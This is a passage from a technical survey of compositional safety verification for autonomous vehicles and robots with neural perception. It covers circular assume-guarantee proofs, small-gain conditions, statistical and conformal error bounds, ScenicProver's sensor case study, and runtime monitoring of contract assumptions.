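- Strong satisfaction: the output also meets the guarantee at time 0, whatever the other components do, and whenever the inputs meet the assumption up to time t, the output meets the guarantee for some further time δ. This δ must be above zero but may vary.

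If the components form a chain with no feedback, it is enough for each to satisfy its contract weakly. With feedback, the theorem requires at least one component in every feedback loop to satisfy its contract strongly, and the rest to do so weakly. Each component's guarantee must also imply the assumptions of the components that receive its output.

The proof resembles the induction over steps. Suppose the guarantees hold up to some time T and not beyond. They also hold at T itself, under a condition explained below. The strongly satisfied contract's guarantee then holds until T + δ, and the other components' guarantees follow from it around the circle, which contradicts the assumption that the guarantees do not hold beyond T.

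The extra condition is that a guarantee that holds at every moment before T must also hold at T. "At most 1" has this property for a continuous signal, but "less than 1" doesn't. Suppose a component copies its input and guarantees an output below 1 if the input is below 1. It strongly satisfies this contract, because a continuous signal that is below 1 stays below 1 a little longer. In a loop, however, the signal can rise steadily from 0 and reach 1. As it approaches 1, δ shrinks, so the extensions never take the guarantee as far as the moment the signal reaches 1. A circular proof for a brake in continuous time should therefore guarantee a gap of at least one centimetre, say, instead of a gap above zero. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) imposes the same two requirements on feedback in systems that combine continuous motion with sudden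 jumps.

Engineers can often get strong satisfaction by sampling or delaying an output. With either change, the square-root example has only one solution, in which the output stays at 0. A camera already has such a delay. If the current estimate comes from an image taken 0.05 seconds ago, braking that begins now can't have tilted that image. The delay can then serve as δ, provided the error bound also covers how far the car travels in that time.

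Another way is to leave some slack between one component's guarantee and the next component's assumption. Continuous signals take time to use up the slack, and that time is δ. *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) connects strong satisfaction to robust safety, which means that the component stays safe even if its equations of motion are slightly wrong. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) uses a single δ for all times, so its proof can advance in equal intervals, much like the discrete proof.

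Many physical models don't need strong satisfaction. Saoud and colleagues prove that weak satisfaction is enough, even with feedback, under three conditions. The contracts may require only that signals stay within fixed sets. The equations of motion must have a Lipschitz constant, which rules out the square root because it is infinitely steep at zero. Each component's output must depend only on its state, so an input takes time to affect the output. This rules out components that copy their input directly, like those in the first example.

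### When the bounds feed each other

So far each guarantee has either held or failed. Often, though, the estimation error grows gradually with the braking, and the braking grows with the error. Kim, Arcak and Seshia (2017), in *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, describe this with a family of contracts, one for each size of input, with weaker guarantees for larger inputs.

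Suppose the estimation error e, in metres, is at most 1 + 0.25b, where b is the hardest braking so far in m/s². Suppose also that the controller brakes by at most 2 m/s² for each metre of error. Substituting one bound into the other gives e ≤ 1 + 0.5e. The brakes can't exceed 8 m/s², so the error is at most 3 metres whatever the controller does. Starting from that bound, we can apply the inequality again and again. The second line shows a more nervous controller, which brakes by up to 6 m/s² per metre of error:

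```
e <= 1 + 0.5e:   3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125, ...   approaches 2
e <= 1 + 1.5e:   3, 5.5, 9.25, 14.875, ...  grows without limit
```

With the first controller, the error is at most 2 metres and the braking at most 4 m/s². With the second, each round gives a worse bound than the last, so the circular argument doesn't improve on the 3-metre bound we already had. The number multiplying e is the loop's gain, and the small-gain condition requires it to be below 1. When it is, the bounds approach β/(1 − γ), where γ is the gain and β is the constant term. For the first controller, this is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

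The starting bound is essential because an infinite error would otherwise satisfy e ≤ 1 + 0.5e. According to Saoud and colleagues, the theorem by Kim and colleagues avoids circular reasoning by requiring at least one component to satisfy some contract whatever the others do. A closely related theorem in Al Khatib and Zamani's *Controller synthesis for interconnected systems using parametric assume-guarantee contracts* requires a starting set of bounds that holds and a sequence of bounds that converges.

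In continuous time, the initial state can provide the starting bound. Saoud and colleagues derive the same limit, β/(1 − γ), for a continuous signal that starts within it. The small gain provides the slack that strong satisfaction needs. In the example, assuming an error of at most 2.2 metres guarantees an error of at most 2.1 metres. With a gain of 1.5, the same assumption guarantees only 4.3 metres, which is too weak to establish the assumption.

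### Which proof rules allow circles

Some tools, including Pacti, reject circular dependencies to avoid unsound circular proofs. Sharf and colleagues define composition only for chains of components. They use induction over time only to check that a single component meets its contract.

Other methods allow circular dependencies because each component's next state depends only on the others' current values. In *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) search for matching contracts and controllers together in networks of linear systems where every part may affect every other. They choose the form of the contracts so that the matching combinations make up a convex set, which makes the search much easier.

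In *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025) adjust two contracts in turn. They compute the largest disturbance the first component can tolerate and require the second to stay within it. They then compute what the second can tolerate under this stricter requirement, require the first to stay within that, and repeat until the contracts stop changing. If the process ends, the contracts are correct, but the theorem doesn't show that it will end.

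| Method | Circles | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pacti | rejected if an assumption restricts the feedback | none |
| Sharf and colleagues | no | chains only |
| Saoud and colleagues | yes | strong satisfaction somewhere in each circle, or Lipschitz motion and fixed sets |
| Takayama and colleagues | yes, between planner and controller | commands held between samples |
| Kim and colleagues | yes, in discrete time | a starting bound and a small gain |
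| Ghasemi and colleagues | yes, in discrete time | linear systems |
| Monir and colleagues | yes, in discrete time | the adjustment must end |

A team whose tool does not support circular reasoning can still handle the pitching camera. The team can either give the estimator an unconditional error bound of 4 metres, or treat the estimator, controller and car as one component and prove the induction by hand. The second option keeps the tighter threshold, but the team would have to prove the whole component again for a new camera whose error depends on braking in a different way.

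## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

The brake's proof assumes that the estimated gap exceeds the true gap by at most 1.5 metres at every decision. Tests of a neural network can't establish that, but they can support a weaker claim, such as "the error stays within 1.5 metres on at least 99 per cent of runs", where a run is one complete drive. The guarantee for the whole car then also holds only with some probability.

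### Two percentages in one guarantee

A success rate measured in tests comes from a sample, so it needs a second percentage for how far we can trust it. Suppose a simulated machine completes 1,752 runs without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, but if it were 0.39 per cent, the chance of such a clean record would be only about one in 1,000. We can therefore conclude, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that at least 99.61 per cent of runs succeed. In general, n runs without a failure support a success rate of

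p = (1 − c)^(1/n)

at confidence c. If some runs fail, a standard method called the Clopper-Pearson interval gives the corresponding figure.

The probability p is a lower bound on the machine's true success rate, and c is the confidence in that bound. If many teams each ran such a test at 99.9 per cent confidence, at least 99.9 per cent of them would get a bound no higher than the true rate. More testing usually supports a higher p at the same confidence, but it doesn't make the machine safer.

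The probability that a component meets its contract also depends on the mix of conditions, because the component meets its contract on every run where the assumption is false. If an estimator's contract assumes no fog and 90 per cent of the test runs are foggy, the estimator meets its contract on at least 90 per cent of runs, even if it is wrong on every clear run.

### Adding up the chances of failure

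Suppose the estimator meets its contract on 99 per cent of runs and the brakes meet theirs on 98 per cent. The car is sure to be safe only when both do. At worst, their failures never coincide, so at most 1 + 2 = 3 per cent of runs contain a failure. In symbols:

P(both hold) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1

Multiplying the two figures gives 97.02 per cent instead of 97, but this is valid only if the failures are independent. If the camera fails mainly in bright sun and the brakes mainly on wet roads, the failures rarely coincide and the correct figure may be 97 per cent.

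*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule for the probabilities but multiplies the confidences. Each probability may be too high because the tests happened to go well. If the two sets of tests are independent, the chance that neither probability is too high is at least c₁c₂, or 99.8 per cent for two confidences of 99.9 per cent. If both probabilities come from the same runs, one lucky sample can affect both, and the safe formula is again c₁ + c₂ − 1. The difference is negligible in this example, but for ten confidences of 90 per cent, multiplying gives 35 per cent and the safe formula gives zero. Neither formula helps if the tests share a mistake, such as a simulator with unrealistically light rain, because each confidence is then wrong.

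### An emergency brake with three sensors

The tool ScenicProver combines simulation results, assumptions and proofs in the proof assistant Lean. It extends Scenic, a programming language for describing random traffic scenes. In the main example, one car follows another and must never come within 5 metres of it.

Each of the three simulated sensors reports the true distance plus an error. The radar sometimes overestimates the distance, especially if the car ahead is narrow. The laser sometimes underestimates it in rain or snow, and the camera always adds a small random error. The software uses the median of the three readings, which is within 0.1 metres of the true distance whenever two of the readings are. For example, if the true distance is 20 metres and the sensors read 26, 19.95 and 20.05, the median is 20.05.

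The evidence for each part of the argument is as follows:

| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Radar is accurate to 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | assumed |
| Laser is accurate to 0.1 m without rain or snow | assumed |
| Median filter outputs the middle reading | proved in Lean |
| Distance is accurate to 0.1 m when both sensors' conditions hold | proved in Lean from the three claims above |
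| Distance is accurate to 0.1 m in all other conditions | tested in simulation |
| Speedometer is exact | assumed |
| Safety filter brakes fully when the measured distance is too short | proved in Lean |
| Full braking slows the car by a set amount at each step | assumed, with 99% probability at 99.9% confidence |
| The contracts together keep the car more than 5 m away | proved in Lean |

The camera has no contract. The contract for the whole car assumes that the car starts from a standstill, far enough behind the other car, and that neither car's speed exceeds 5.4 (about 12 mph if the unit is metres per second).

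The assumed sensor specifications cover about 35 per cent of the scenes, so the tool can spend all its simulation time on the other 65. An operation called weak merge joins the two cases:

weak merge of (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) = (A₁ or A₂, G₁ or G₂)

This can lose information. Merging "within 1 metre by day" with "within 3 metres at night" leaves only "within 3 metres, by day or night". Here both contracts guarantee the same accuracy, so nothing is lost. Since every scene belongs to exactly one case, the probability is a weighted average:

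p = p₁ × P(A₁) + p₂ × (1 − P(A₁))

With p₁ = 1, P(A₁) = 0.35 and a tested bound of 93.34 per cent for p₂, this gives about 95.7 per cent. The tool calculates from counts and gets 95.59 per cent. It counts each scene within the specifications as a success without simulating it, because the weather and the width of the car ahead are known before the simulation starts.

Adding the assumed figure for the brakes gives the result for the whole car. Both analyses used eight hours of simulation, and both results hold with 99.8 per cent confidence.

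| Analysis | Perception | Brakes | Whole car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulating all conditions | 92.55% | 99% | 91.55% |
| Simulating only conditions outside the specifications | 95.59% | 99% | 94.59% |

The second analysis passed 91.55 per cent within 15 minutes. The first tested only perception, according to Vin and colleagues' detailed results, although they describe it as testing the whole system. It used the same proofs and the same assumed figure for the brakes as the second, so the entire gain of three percentage points comes from trusting the sensor specifications.

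The published counts give a reason to doubt those specifications. When the tool simulated all conditions, perception was accurate in 93.88 per cent of 3,594 valid runs. According to the second analysis, the same perception system is accurate in at least 95.59 per cent, and chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. If perception never failed within the specifications, there should have been about 130 failures in the first test, but there were 220. The simulated radar and laser may sometimes break the specifications that the analysis assumes, in which case the 94.59 per cent guarantee doesn't hold even for the simulator. Otherwise, the two tests must have differed in some other way.

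The guarantee would need more evidence to apply to a real car. Vin and colleagues claim it only for the simulated system and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. They justify the figure for the brakes by noting that separate tests could establish it.

The second example is a simulated drone that flies along a wall in the wind, using satellite navigation and a camera-based position estimate. Assumed specifications covered 53 per cent of the scenes. Unlike the first example, this one compares the combined analysis with testing the whole system. After eight hours, the combined analysis gave a guarantee of 99.81 per cent and whole-system testing gave 99.61 per cent, both at 99.9 per cent confidence. There were no failures under either method, so the difference comes entirely from the number of successes. Whole-system testing had 1,752, while the combined analysis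 had 1,738 from simulation and another 1,980 credited by proof from the assumptions.

### One reading and one journey

Test reports often give a failure rate per image or per reading, which is hard to turn into a rate per journey. Suppose one reading in 10,000 breaks the error bound. At ten readings a second, an hour contains 36,000 readings, and adding up their chances of failure gives an upper limit of 3.6 on the probability of at least one failure. This limit is useless because no probability can exceed 1. The sum reaches 1 after 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

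The true figure depends on how the failures cluster. All three cases below have the same failure rate per reading:

| How failures occur | Hours with at least one failure |
| --- | --- |
| Independently of each other | 97% |
| In bursts of 50 readings | 7% |
| On every reading, in one hour out of 10,000 | 0.01% |

Clustering makes a failure-free hour more likely, but each burst is more dangerous than a single bad reading. At 20 metres per second, the car travels two metres during one reading and 100 metres during a burst of 50. Bursts also defeat safeguards that rely on repetition, such as software that waits for three successive readings to agree. If errors were independent, the chance that any given three readings were all wrong would be one in 10¹², but during a burst all three are wrong together.

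ScenicProver avoids this problem by counting whole runs. A run fails if anything in it goes wrong, so the count reflects any clustering within the run. But the result applies only to runs of that length and kind. A car that succeeds on exactly 94.59 per cent of runs has about a two-in-three chance of failing at least once in 20 independent runs.

Showing a lower failure rate takes much more testing. About 6.9 million runs without a failure are needed to show with 99.9 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails. The whole-drone test completed 1,752 runs in eight hours, and at that speed 6.9 million runs would take 3.6 years of continuous testing.

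### Error models from confusion matrices

Engineers can measure the estimator's errors and use them to calculate how often the closed loop will fail, instead of counting failed runs. They usually start with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the estimator reports each answer for each true one. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter adapted from papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, uses such tables for a car approaching a crosswalk. The car must stop if and only if a pedestrian is waiting.

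At each step, the model draws a report at random, using the frequencies for the true situation and the current distance, and the controller acts on that report. The result is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. A model checker can then compute the probability that the car meets its requirement.

The frequencies came from a lidar-based detector and nuScenes, a public set of recordings of city driving. In every distance band up to 40 metres, the detector missed about a third of the pedestrians in each frame. That figure overstates the problem for a braking car, which needs to detect only one pedestrian in a group. In 22 per cent of frames with pedestrians between 11 and 20 metres away, the detector missed all of them. Tuning a detector to miss fewer pedestrians doesn't always help, because it then tends to report more pedestrians who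 aren't there, and the car stops when it shouldn't.

The model draws a new error at every step, independently of the last. Tracking across frames is left to future work. If a detector misses a pedestrian in a third of frames independently, the chance of ten misses in a row is about one in 59,000. But a pedestrian standing behind a parked van may stay undetected in all ten frames, so the model is probably too optimistic about missed obstacles.

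### Separate models for bright and dark

A single confusion matrix also hides differences between conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, study TaxiNet, the aircraft taxiing network from the worst-case analysis above. The network put the heading in the right interval for 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones. They therefore build one model for each condition and define a scenario as a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20.

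For each scenario, a vector b lists the chance of failure from every starting state, and a matrix A lists the chances of ending in each of the other states. Two scenarios in a row have a failure vector of

b₁ + A₁b₂

because the aircraft either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second. The table gives the worst-case chance of failure for an aircraft that has at least a 90 per cent chance of starting in the centre and pointing straight.

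| Lighting | Chance of leaving the safe area |
| --- | --- |
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% |

The single model overstates the risk tenfold for an aircraft that taxis only in good light and greatly understates it for one that taxis only in the dark.

The other example is a small simulated racing car that navigates by lidar. From a similarly good start, its probability of failure was at most 6.9 per cent on four right turns and at most 33.8 per cent on four left turns. It never failed on four straights. For a right turn, two straights and a left turn, the figure was 51.4 per cent, higher than for four left turns. The car's position as it enters a bend therefore seems to matter a great deal, and the matrix A carries that information from one segment to the next.

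If nobody knows the order of the scenarios in advance, a further rule still gives a bound. It needs a condition on the probabilities of the states that works like an invariant. If the condition holds before a scenario, the chance of failure in that scenario must be at most ε, and the condition must hold again afterwards for the runs that survive. Then k scenarios in any order fail with a probability of at most

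1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

Watson and colleagues illustrate the check with a system that has two ordinary states. The chance of failure is 20 per cent from one and 10 per cent from the other, and the condition is that neither state has a probability above 70 per cent. The chance of failure is therefore at most 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17 per cent, though the paper gives 15, apparently by mistake. The condition holds again after each scenario, so the probability of at least one failure in five successive scenarios is at most 1 − 0.83⁵, or 61 per cent.

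For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark, ε is 30.6 per cent, and the bound reaches 84 per cent after five scenarios. Even with an ε of 1 per cent, which is possible in bright light, the bound reaches 63 per cent after 100 scenarios. For the racing car, ε is 74 per cent on arbitrary tracks and 13 per cent on tracks without left turns. Only an ε of zero, which the car has on straights, gives a useful bound for a journey of any length.

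Watson and colleagues warn against taking these figures literally, because the models are crude. The figures also depend on treating the measured frequencies as exact. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces each frequency with a Clopper-Pearson interval and has the model checker use the worst values within the intervals. The resulting guarantee includes both a probability of success and a level of confidence in the data behind it, but it can be very conservative. For a simulated agent heading for a waypoint, the guaranteed success rate was 58 per cent, although every test run in the original conditions succeeded.

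Peper and colleagues also calculate the probability that a new environment still fits the model. It was 65 to 78 per cent when nothing had changed and zero for the ten environments with strongly biased estimates. They left out smaller biases because they couldn't tell whether those environments fitted the model. Each probability is a median over all states, so the fit may be worse in up to half of them.

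### Bounds from conformal prediction

The brake's proof needs a limit in metres more than a table of frequencies, and conformal prediction can supply one. Engineers collect N errors from situations where they know the truth, sort them from smallest to largest, and take as the bound the error in position

(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the acceptable chance of a larger error. With 99 errors and α = 5 per cent, this is the 95th smallest. If a new error arises in the same way as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the bound.

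The argument works for errors of any distribution. It requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It also needs enough data. For a failure chance of one in 10,000, the formula gives a finite bound only with at least 9,999 old errors.

The 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 errors the engineers might have collected. For the one set they have, the probability may be lower. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) therefore use a version that adds a confidence level. With 99 errors, it guarantees a probability of about 92 per cent at 90 per cent confidence.

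Successive readings from one run aren't exchangeable, because they share the same lighting and obstacle. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes the common remedy of computing a bound for each time step from many runs and adding up the failure probabilities. For the bounds to hold with 95 per cent probability over 100 steps, each must hold with 99.95 per cent probability, which requires at least 1,999 runs and tends to make the bounds very wide.

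Another remedy is to record only the largest error in each run. Runs are exchangeable if they start independently under the same conditions. With 99 recorded runs, there is a 95 per cent probability that the error throughout a new run stays at or below the 95th smallest of these maximums. If that value is 1.5 metres and the other contracts always hold, the braking proof covers at least 95 per cent of runs.

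A single bound for the whole run has to allow for the worst moment. Geng and colleagues divide the possible states into regions and compute a bound for each, since a camera may blur at high speed and a lidar may get misleading reflections only at some angles. A search algorithm chooses the regions and divides the permitted probability of failure among them. They then compute the reachable set, which contains every state the machine can reach if the bounds hold. For a simulated car climbing a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, these sets were much smaller than those computed from bounds that vary only over time.

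### When the controller changes the data

Like the conformance rates measured for perception contracts, a conformal bound may not hold for a new controller, because its runs come from a different distribution. Suppose engineers record the estimator's errors while the car uses its original braking threshold of 27.51 metres, and obtain a bound of 1.5 metres. If they then raise the threshold to allow for this error, the car will make its critical decisions farther from the lorry, where the errors may be larger.

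Binny and Dixit study this effect among vehicles that react to one another. If one vehicle starts to keep a wider distance, the others move differently, and the errors in its predictions of their movements change. Their method runs the new controller, collects the new errors, computes a new bound from them, and repeats until the bound stops changing.

Whether it settles depends on how strongly each step affects the next. Suppose the bound is 1.5 metres with no safety margin and grows by a fixed amount for each metre of margin:

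```
grows by 0.5 m per metre:   1.5, 2.25, 2.63, 2.81, ...   approaches 3
grows by 1.2 m per metre:   1.5, 3.3, 5.46, 8.05, ...    grows without limit
```

The amount has to be below 1, as in the small-gain condition for circular contracts. In simulations with two and three vehicles, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6 per cent over other conformal methods. The convergence proof assumes that a small change in the margin changes the runs only slightly. Binny and Dixit justify this assumption for controllers that don't switch abruptly, but their argument is harder to extend to an emergency brake that applies either full braking or none.

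Engineers can also keep the old bound and add an allowance for the new controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) derives such an allowance from a limit on how much changing the controller can alter the errors.

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) takes a third approach. It assumes that a new controller affects how often the machine visits each state but not the errors that occur there. A separate error bound for each small region of states then remains usable, with some allowance for differences within the region. This would suit a camera whose error depends only on the distance to the lorry. For the camera that pitches under braking, the regions would also have to account for the car's deceleration.

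## What the guarantee rests on, and what happens when an assumption fails

Composing the emergency brake's three contracts eliminated the estimates, but the guarantee still depends on conditions that no proof can establish. Two of them, no fog and a dry road, appear in the combined contract. Most of the others are part of the claim that each real component meets its own contract.

| Condition | What the brake's proof needs | How it can fail |
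| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant model | Full braking slows the car by at least 8 m/s², without delay | Worn tyres, slow hydraulics |
| Rated conditions | No fog, dry road | The car enters a fog bank |
| Conformance | Gap overstated by at most 1.5 m, speed understated by at most 0.5 m/s | A lorry unlike any in the tests |
| Starting state | The lorry appears in the estimate while the car can still stop | Late detection |
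| Timing | A decision every 0.1 s, on current estimates | An overloaded computer |
| No tampering | Nobody interferes with the sensors | A laser aimed at the lidar |

A reasonable condition can ruin a proof if the model applies it in the wrong place. The brake's proof assumes only at the start that the car has room to stop. If the model imposed this at every decision, the proof would ignore every run in which the car no longer had room to stop because it had failed to brake. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, show that this mistake can let through a faulty controller that checks only that the car won't reach the obstacle before the next decision. The model in effect keeps moving the obstacle out of the car's way. A second mistake is to restrict the modelled car so much that it can only brake, which makes any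 controller look safe. The paper proves conditions on the invariant that rule out both mistakes.

### What published proofs assume

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical machinery. Of the papers, 43 are about verification, 36 about control and 25 about runtime assurance (checks and safeguards that work while the system is running).

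The survey used grounded theory, a method in which researchers develop their categories from the material. They first marked each guarantee, the assumptions behind it and any statement of what happens if an assumption fails. They then labelled the assumptions with 14 tags, such as "timing" and "perception", and finally sorted the tags into four groups. This produced 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. An assumption could have several tags, and the shares below are of all 637 tags:

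| Group | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Modelling, such as the choice of equations and their accuracy | 53.8% |
| External constraints, such as other road users and faults | 19.0% |
| Physical, such as actuator limits, starting states and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety claims than of those behind claims about performance or about whether a workable plan exists. Li and colleagues had expected many perception assumptions behind safety claims, because perception errors are a well-known cause of unsafe behaviour. They also found fewer assumptions about sensor quality than they expected. One of the exceptions they cite is a controller whose proof assumes a limit on how many measurements are missing in any window of a given length.

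The most likely explanation is that many papers assume good sensing without stating it. But some papers include perception in a larger abstract model, and the survey may have counted those under its broad "abstraction" tag. The sample also leaves out research on security and real-time scheduling, so its low counts for tampering and timing mean little. The survey describes what researchers write down, which may differ from what engineers check before they deploy a system.

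Li and colleagues recommend that papers state their limits on noise, delay, lost readings and missed objects, and show how changing those limits affects the result.

### What remains when an assumption is false

A contract guarantees nothing once its assumption is false, even if the failure is minor. *Contract-based Design* (Phan-Minh, 2021) gives the example of a car park run by robot valets. The contract assumes that every valet works at a certain speed and guarantees a maximum waiting time. If one car has a flat tyre, its valet is too slow and the assumption is false, so all the other valets could stop working without breaking the contract. Weakening the assumption to allow for one very slow valet would avoid this, but the guaranteed waiting time would then have to cover the worst case.

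Writing one contract for clear weather and another for fog doesn't fully solve the problem either. When the two contracts are combined by conjunction, each assumption must hold for the whole trip. A trip that starts in clear weather and ends in fog satisfies neither assumption, so neither guarantee applies.

Phan-Minh therefore proposes reactive contracts, which list how assumptions may change during operation and the guarantees that must follow each change. For a car, one entry might cover a change from clear weather to fog and require the car to slow to 8 metres per second within five seconds. No two assumptions in the list may allow the same initial state, so it is always clear in the model which one applies, though a real car still has to detect the fog.

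Preparing for a failure can also change what a system does beforehand. In Phan-Minh's simulation, two robots deliver crates among three islands. One bridge is available only while a robot holds down a button, and the buttons can fail. If the button that lets the robots leave their home island might fail, the computed strategy never allows both robots on that island at once, because they could be stranded.

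An emergency brake must also leave room for its fallback. The natural fallback is full braking, which needs no estimates but works only if the car can still stop in time when the fallback takes over. Suppose a monitor always triggers the fallback within 0.3 seconds of the last good estimate. The car may accelerate during that time, so at an estimated 20 metres per second the braking threshold has to rise from 30.34 metres to 35.57. The proof now also assumes that the monitor never takes longer than 0.3 seconds. The fallback itself needs enough grip. Full braking can make up for a blinded camera, but the proof no longer applies to it on ice.

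### Monitoring without the true state

Like the controller, a monitor that checks the estimator's error bound doesn't have the true gap, but it can use a proxy such as disagreement between sensors. If a radar and a camera are each accurate to within 1.5 metres in both directions, their readings differ by at most 3 metres. If they differ by more, at least one sensor has broken its bound, though the monitor can't tell which from the difference alone. Both sensors can also break the bound while still agreeing, for example if both readings are five metres too long. The brake's contract limits only overestimates, so even a large difference doesn't necessarily violate that contract, because one sensor may be reading far too short.

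Comparing successive readings can miss failures too. In the example where the brake was released too early, the estimated gap rose by 0.41 metres when the camera pitched forward, even though the car moved 2.09 metres closer to the lorry. A monitor that tracked the car's movement could calculate that the error had grown by 2.5 metres. The error actually grew from 1.5 to 4 metres, but the monitor couldn't rule out a change from −1 to 1.5 metres, which stays within a two-sided bound of 1.5 metres.

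For this reason, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose monitors that report the probability that an assumption holds. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the seabed and avoids obstacles. Its safety proof rests on six assumptions:

- A1: the vehicle is in a state from which verification succeeded.
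- A2: it moves as the model predicts.
- A3: the error in the distance to an obstacle is bounded.
- A4: the errors in the distance and heading to the pipeline are bounded.
- A5: the detector misses no obstacles.
- A6: it invents no obstacles.

Not all of these matter at once. When the detector reports no obstacle, A3 and A6 are irrelevant, and when it reports one, A5 is. Safety therefore depends on the following:

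```
no obstacle reported:  A1, A2, A4, A5
obstacle reported:     A1, A2, A3, A4, A6
```

The paper's formula swaps A5 and A6, which contradicts the paper's explanation. A monitor built from that formula would not account for a missed obstacle whenever the detector reported no obstacle.

### Combining confidences

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) turned the proposal into a method called CoCo. Engineers first divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small regions and try to verify each one. The regions that pass form the assumption. The engineers then build a monitor for each part of the assumption and combine the monitors' outputs into a single confidence that the proof applies.

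The monitors have to be calibrated, meaning that an assumption holds in 90 per cent of the cases where its monitor outputs 0.9. Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 half the time, when the true probability is 0.8, and 0.5 the other half, when the true probability is 0.7. Its average calibration error is 0.15 and its largest is 0.2. Ruchkin and colleagues add a third measure that counts only overconfidence, which can hide a real danger, whereas underconfidence causes false alarms. In this example, the overconfidence is at most 0.1.

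As with success rates, multiplying the confidences is right only if the assumptions are independent. If one perfectly calibrated monitor reports 0.7 and another 0.6, the probability that both assumptions hold can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. The method has five ways to combine confidences, including the product, a weighted average and functions learned from data. Ruchkin and colleagues prove bounds on the calibration error of the product and the weighted average, and on the overconfidence of the product. So far they have treated the assumptions as conditionally independent, though the same murky water could mislead several monitors at once.

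The assumptions imply safety, so the probability that they all hold is a lower bound on the probability that the machine is safe. The two probabilities are close only if the verified model includes most of the real machine's safe behaviour and breaking an assumption is likely to cause a failure. Breaking the brake's fixed error bound of 1.5 metres is often harmless. An error of five metres doesn't matter when the lorry is 200 metres away, so a monitor of that bound would raise many false alarms. Monitoring a perception contract that excludes mainly harmful errors should work better.

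In case studies of an underwater vehicle and a mountain car, a standard test problem for controllers, the combined confidence was better calibrated than the individual monitors and predicted safety violations. Learned combinations did even better when given data on how the monitors relate to the assumptions. But calibration, like conformance rates, depends on the mix of situations, so a confidence of 0.95 may be unreliable in an unfamiliar setting.

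### Watching the contracts in a simulator

In a simulator the true state is available, so a program can check the contracts directly. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta did this in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* for InterFuser, an existing AI driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The perception contract allowed an error of 2 metres in the distance to another car. The control contract required braking whenever the estimated distance minus 2 metres was at most the braking distance plus 1 metre. A model checker confirmed that these contracts, together with others for the physics, imply that the car never runs into a vehicle ahead.

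They ran 144 motorway scenarios, each in two kinds of weather, and 62 of the 288 runs ended in a crash. For each crash, they checked which contracts the software had broken in the final stretch, when the car was continuously too close to the vehicle ahead.

| Contracts broken before the crash | Crashes |
| --- | --- |
| Perception and control | 51 |
| Perception only | 7 |
| Control only | 1 |
| Neither | 3 |

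In the last three cases, another car had hit InterFuser's car and dragged it forward. The monitor counted this as running into a vehicle ahead, which was a mistake in the set-up.

Splitting the control contract in two showed more precisely where it failed. In 45 crashes, the software did not brake even though its own calculation of the safe distance required it to. In 50, that calculation was wrong. These miscalculations arose when the software misjudged another car's sideways position or angle, particularly when that car was only partly in the lane.

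A broken contract before a crash doesn't show that keeping it would have prevented the crash. By the paper's test, InterFuser's car had room to stop at some point in the final stretch in only one of the 62 cases. Other cars sometimes cut in too closely. InterFuser also looks only 20 metres ahead, and with the assumed braking of 4.6 m/s², a car can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 13.6 metres per second (30 mph) or less.

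The monitors also found problems that counting crashes would miss. Perception broke its contract in 169 runs, and at least 107 of those ended without a crash. Because the monitors need true positions, the method is for testing and can't run as it stands in a car on the road.

### Finding the faulty component

After a failure, contracts also help identify which component is at fault. Graebener and colleagues call a contract idle if its assumption is false, active if its assumption and guarantee both hold, and failed if its assumption holds but its guarantee doesn't. For example, if an estimator's contract assumes clear weather and a four-metre error violates its guarantee, the contract has failed when that error occurs in clear weather but is idle when it occurs in fog.

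Their method extends Pacti to record which component conditions it used to derive each guarantee of the whole system. When a system guarantee fails, engineers start with those conditions and work backwards. One of their examples has three components, whose external inputs are all within the permitted range:

```
component 1:  guarantees a <= 2
component 2:  guarantees b <= 3
component 3:  assumes    a <= 5 and b <= 5
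              guarantees o <= a and o <= b
system:       guarantees o <= 2
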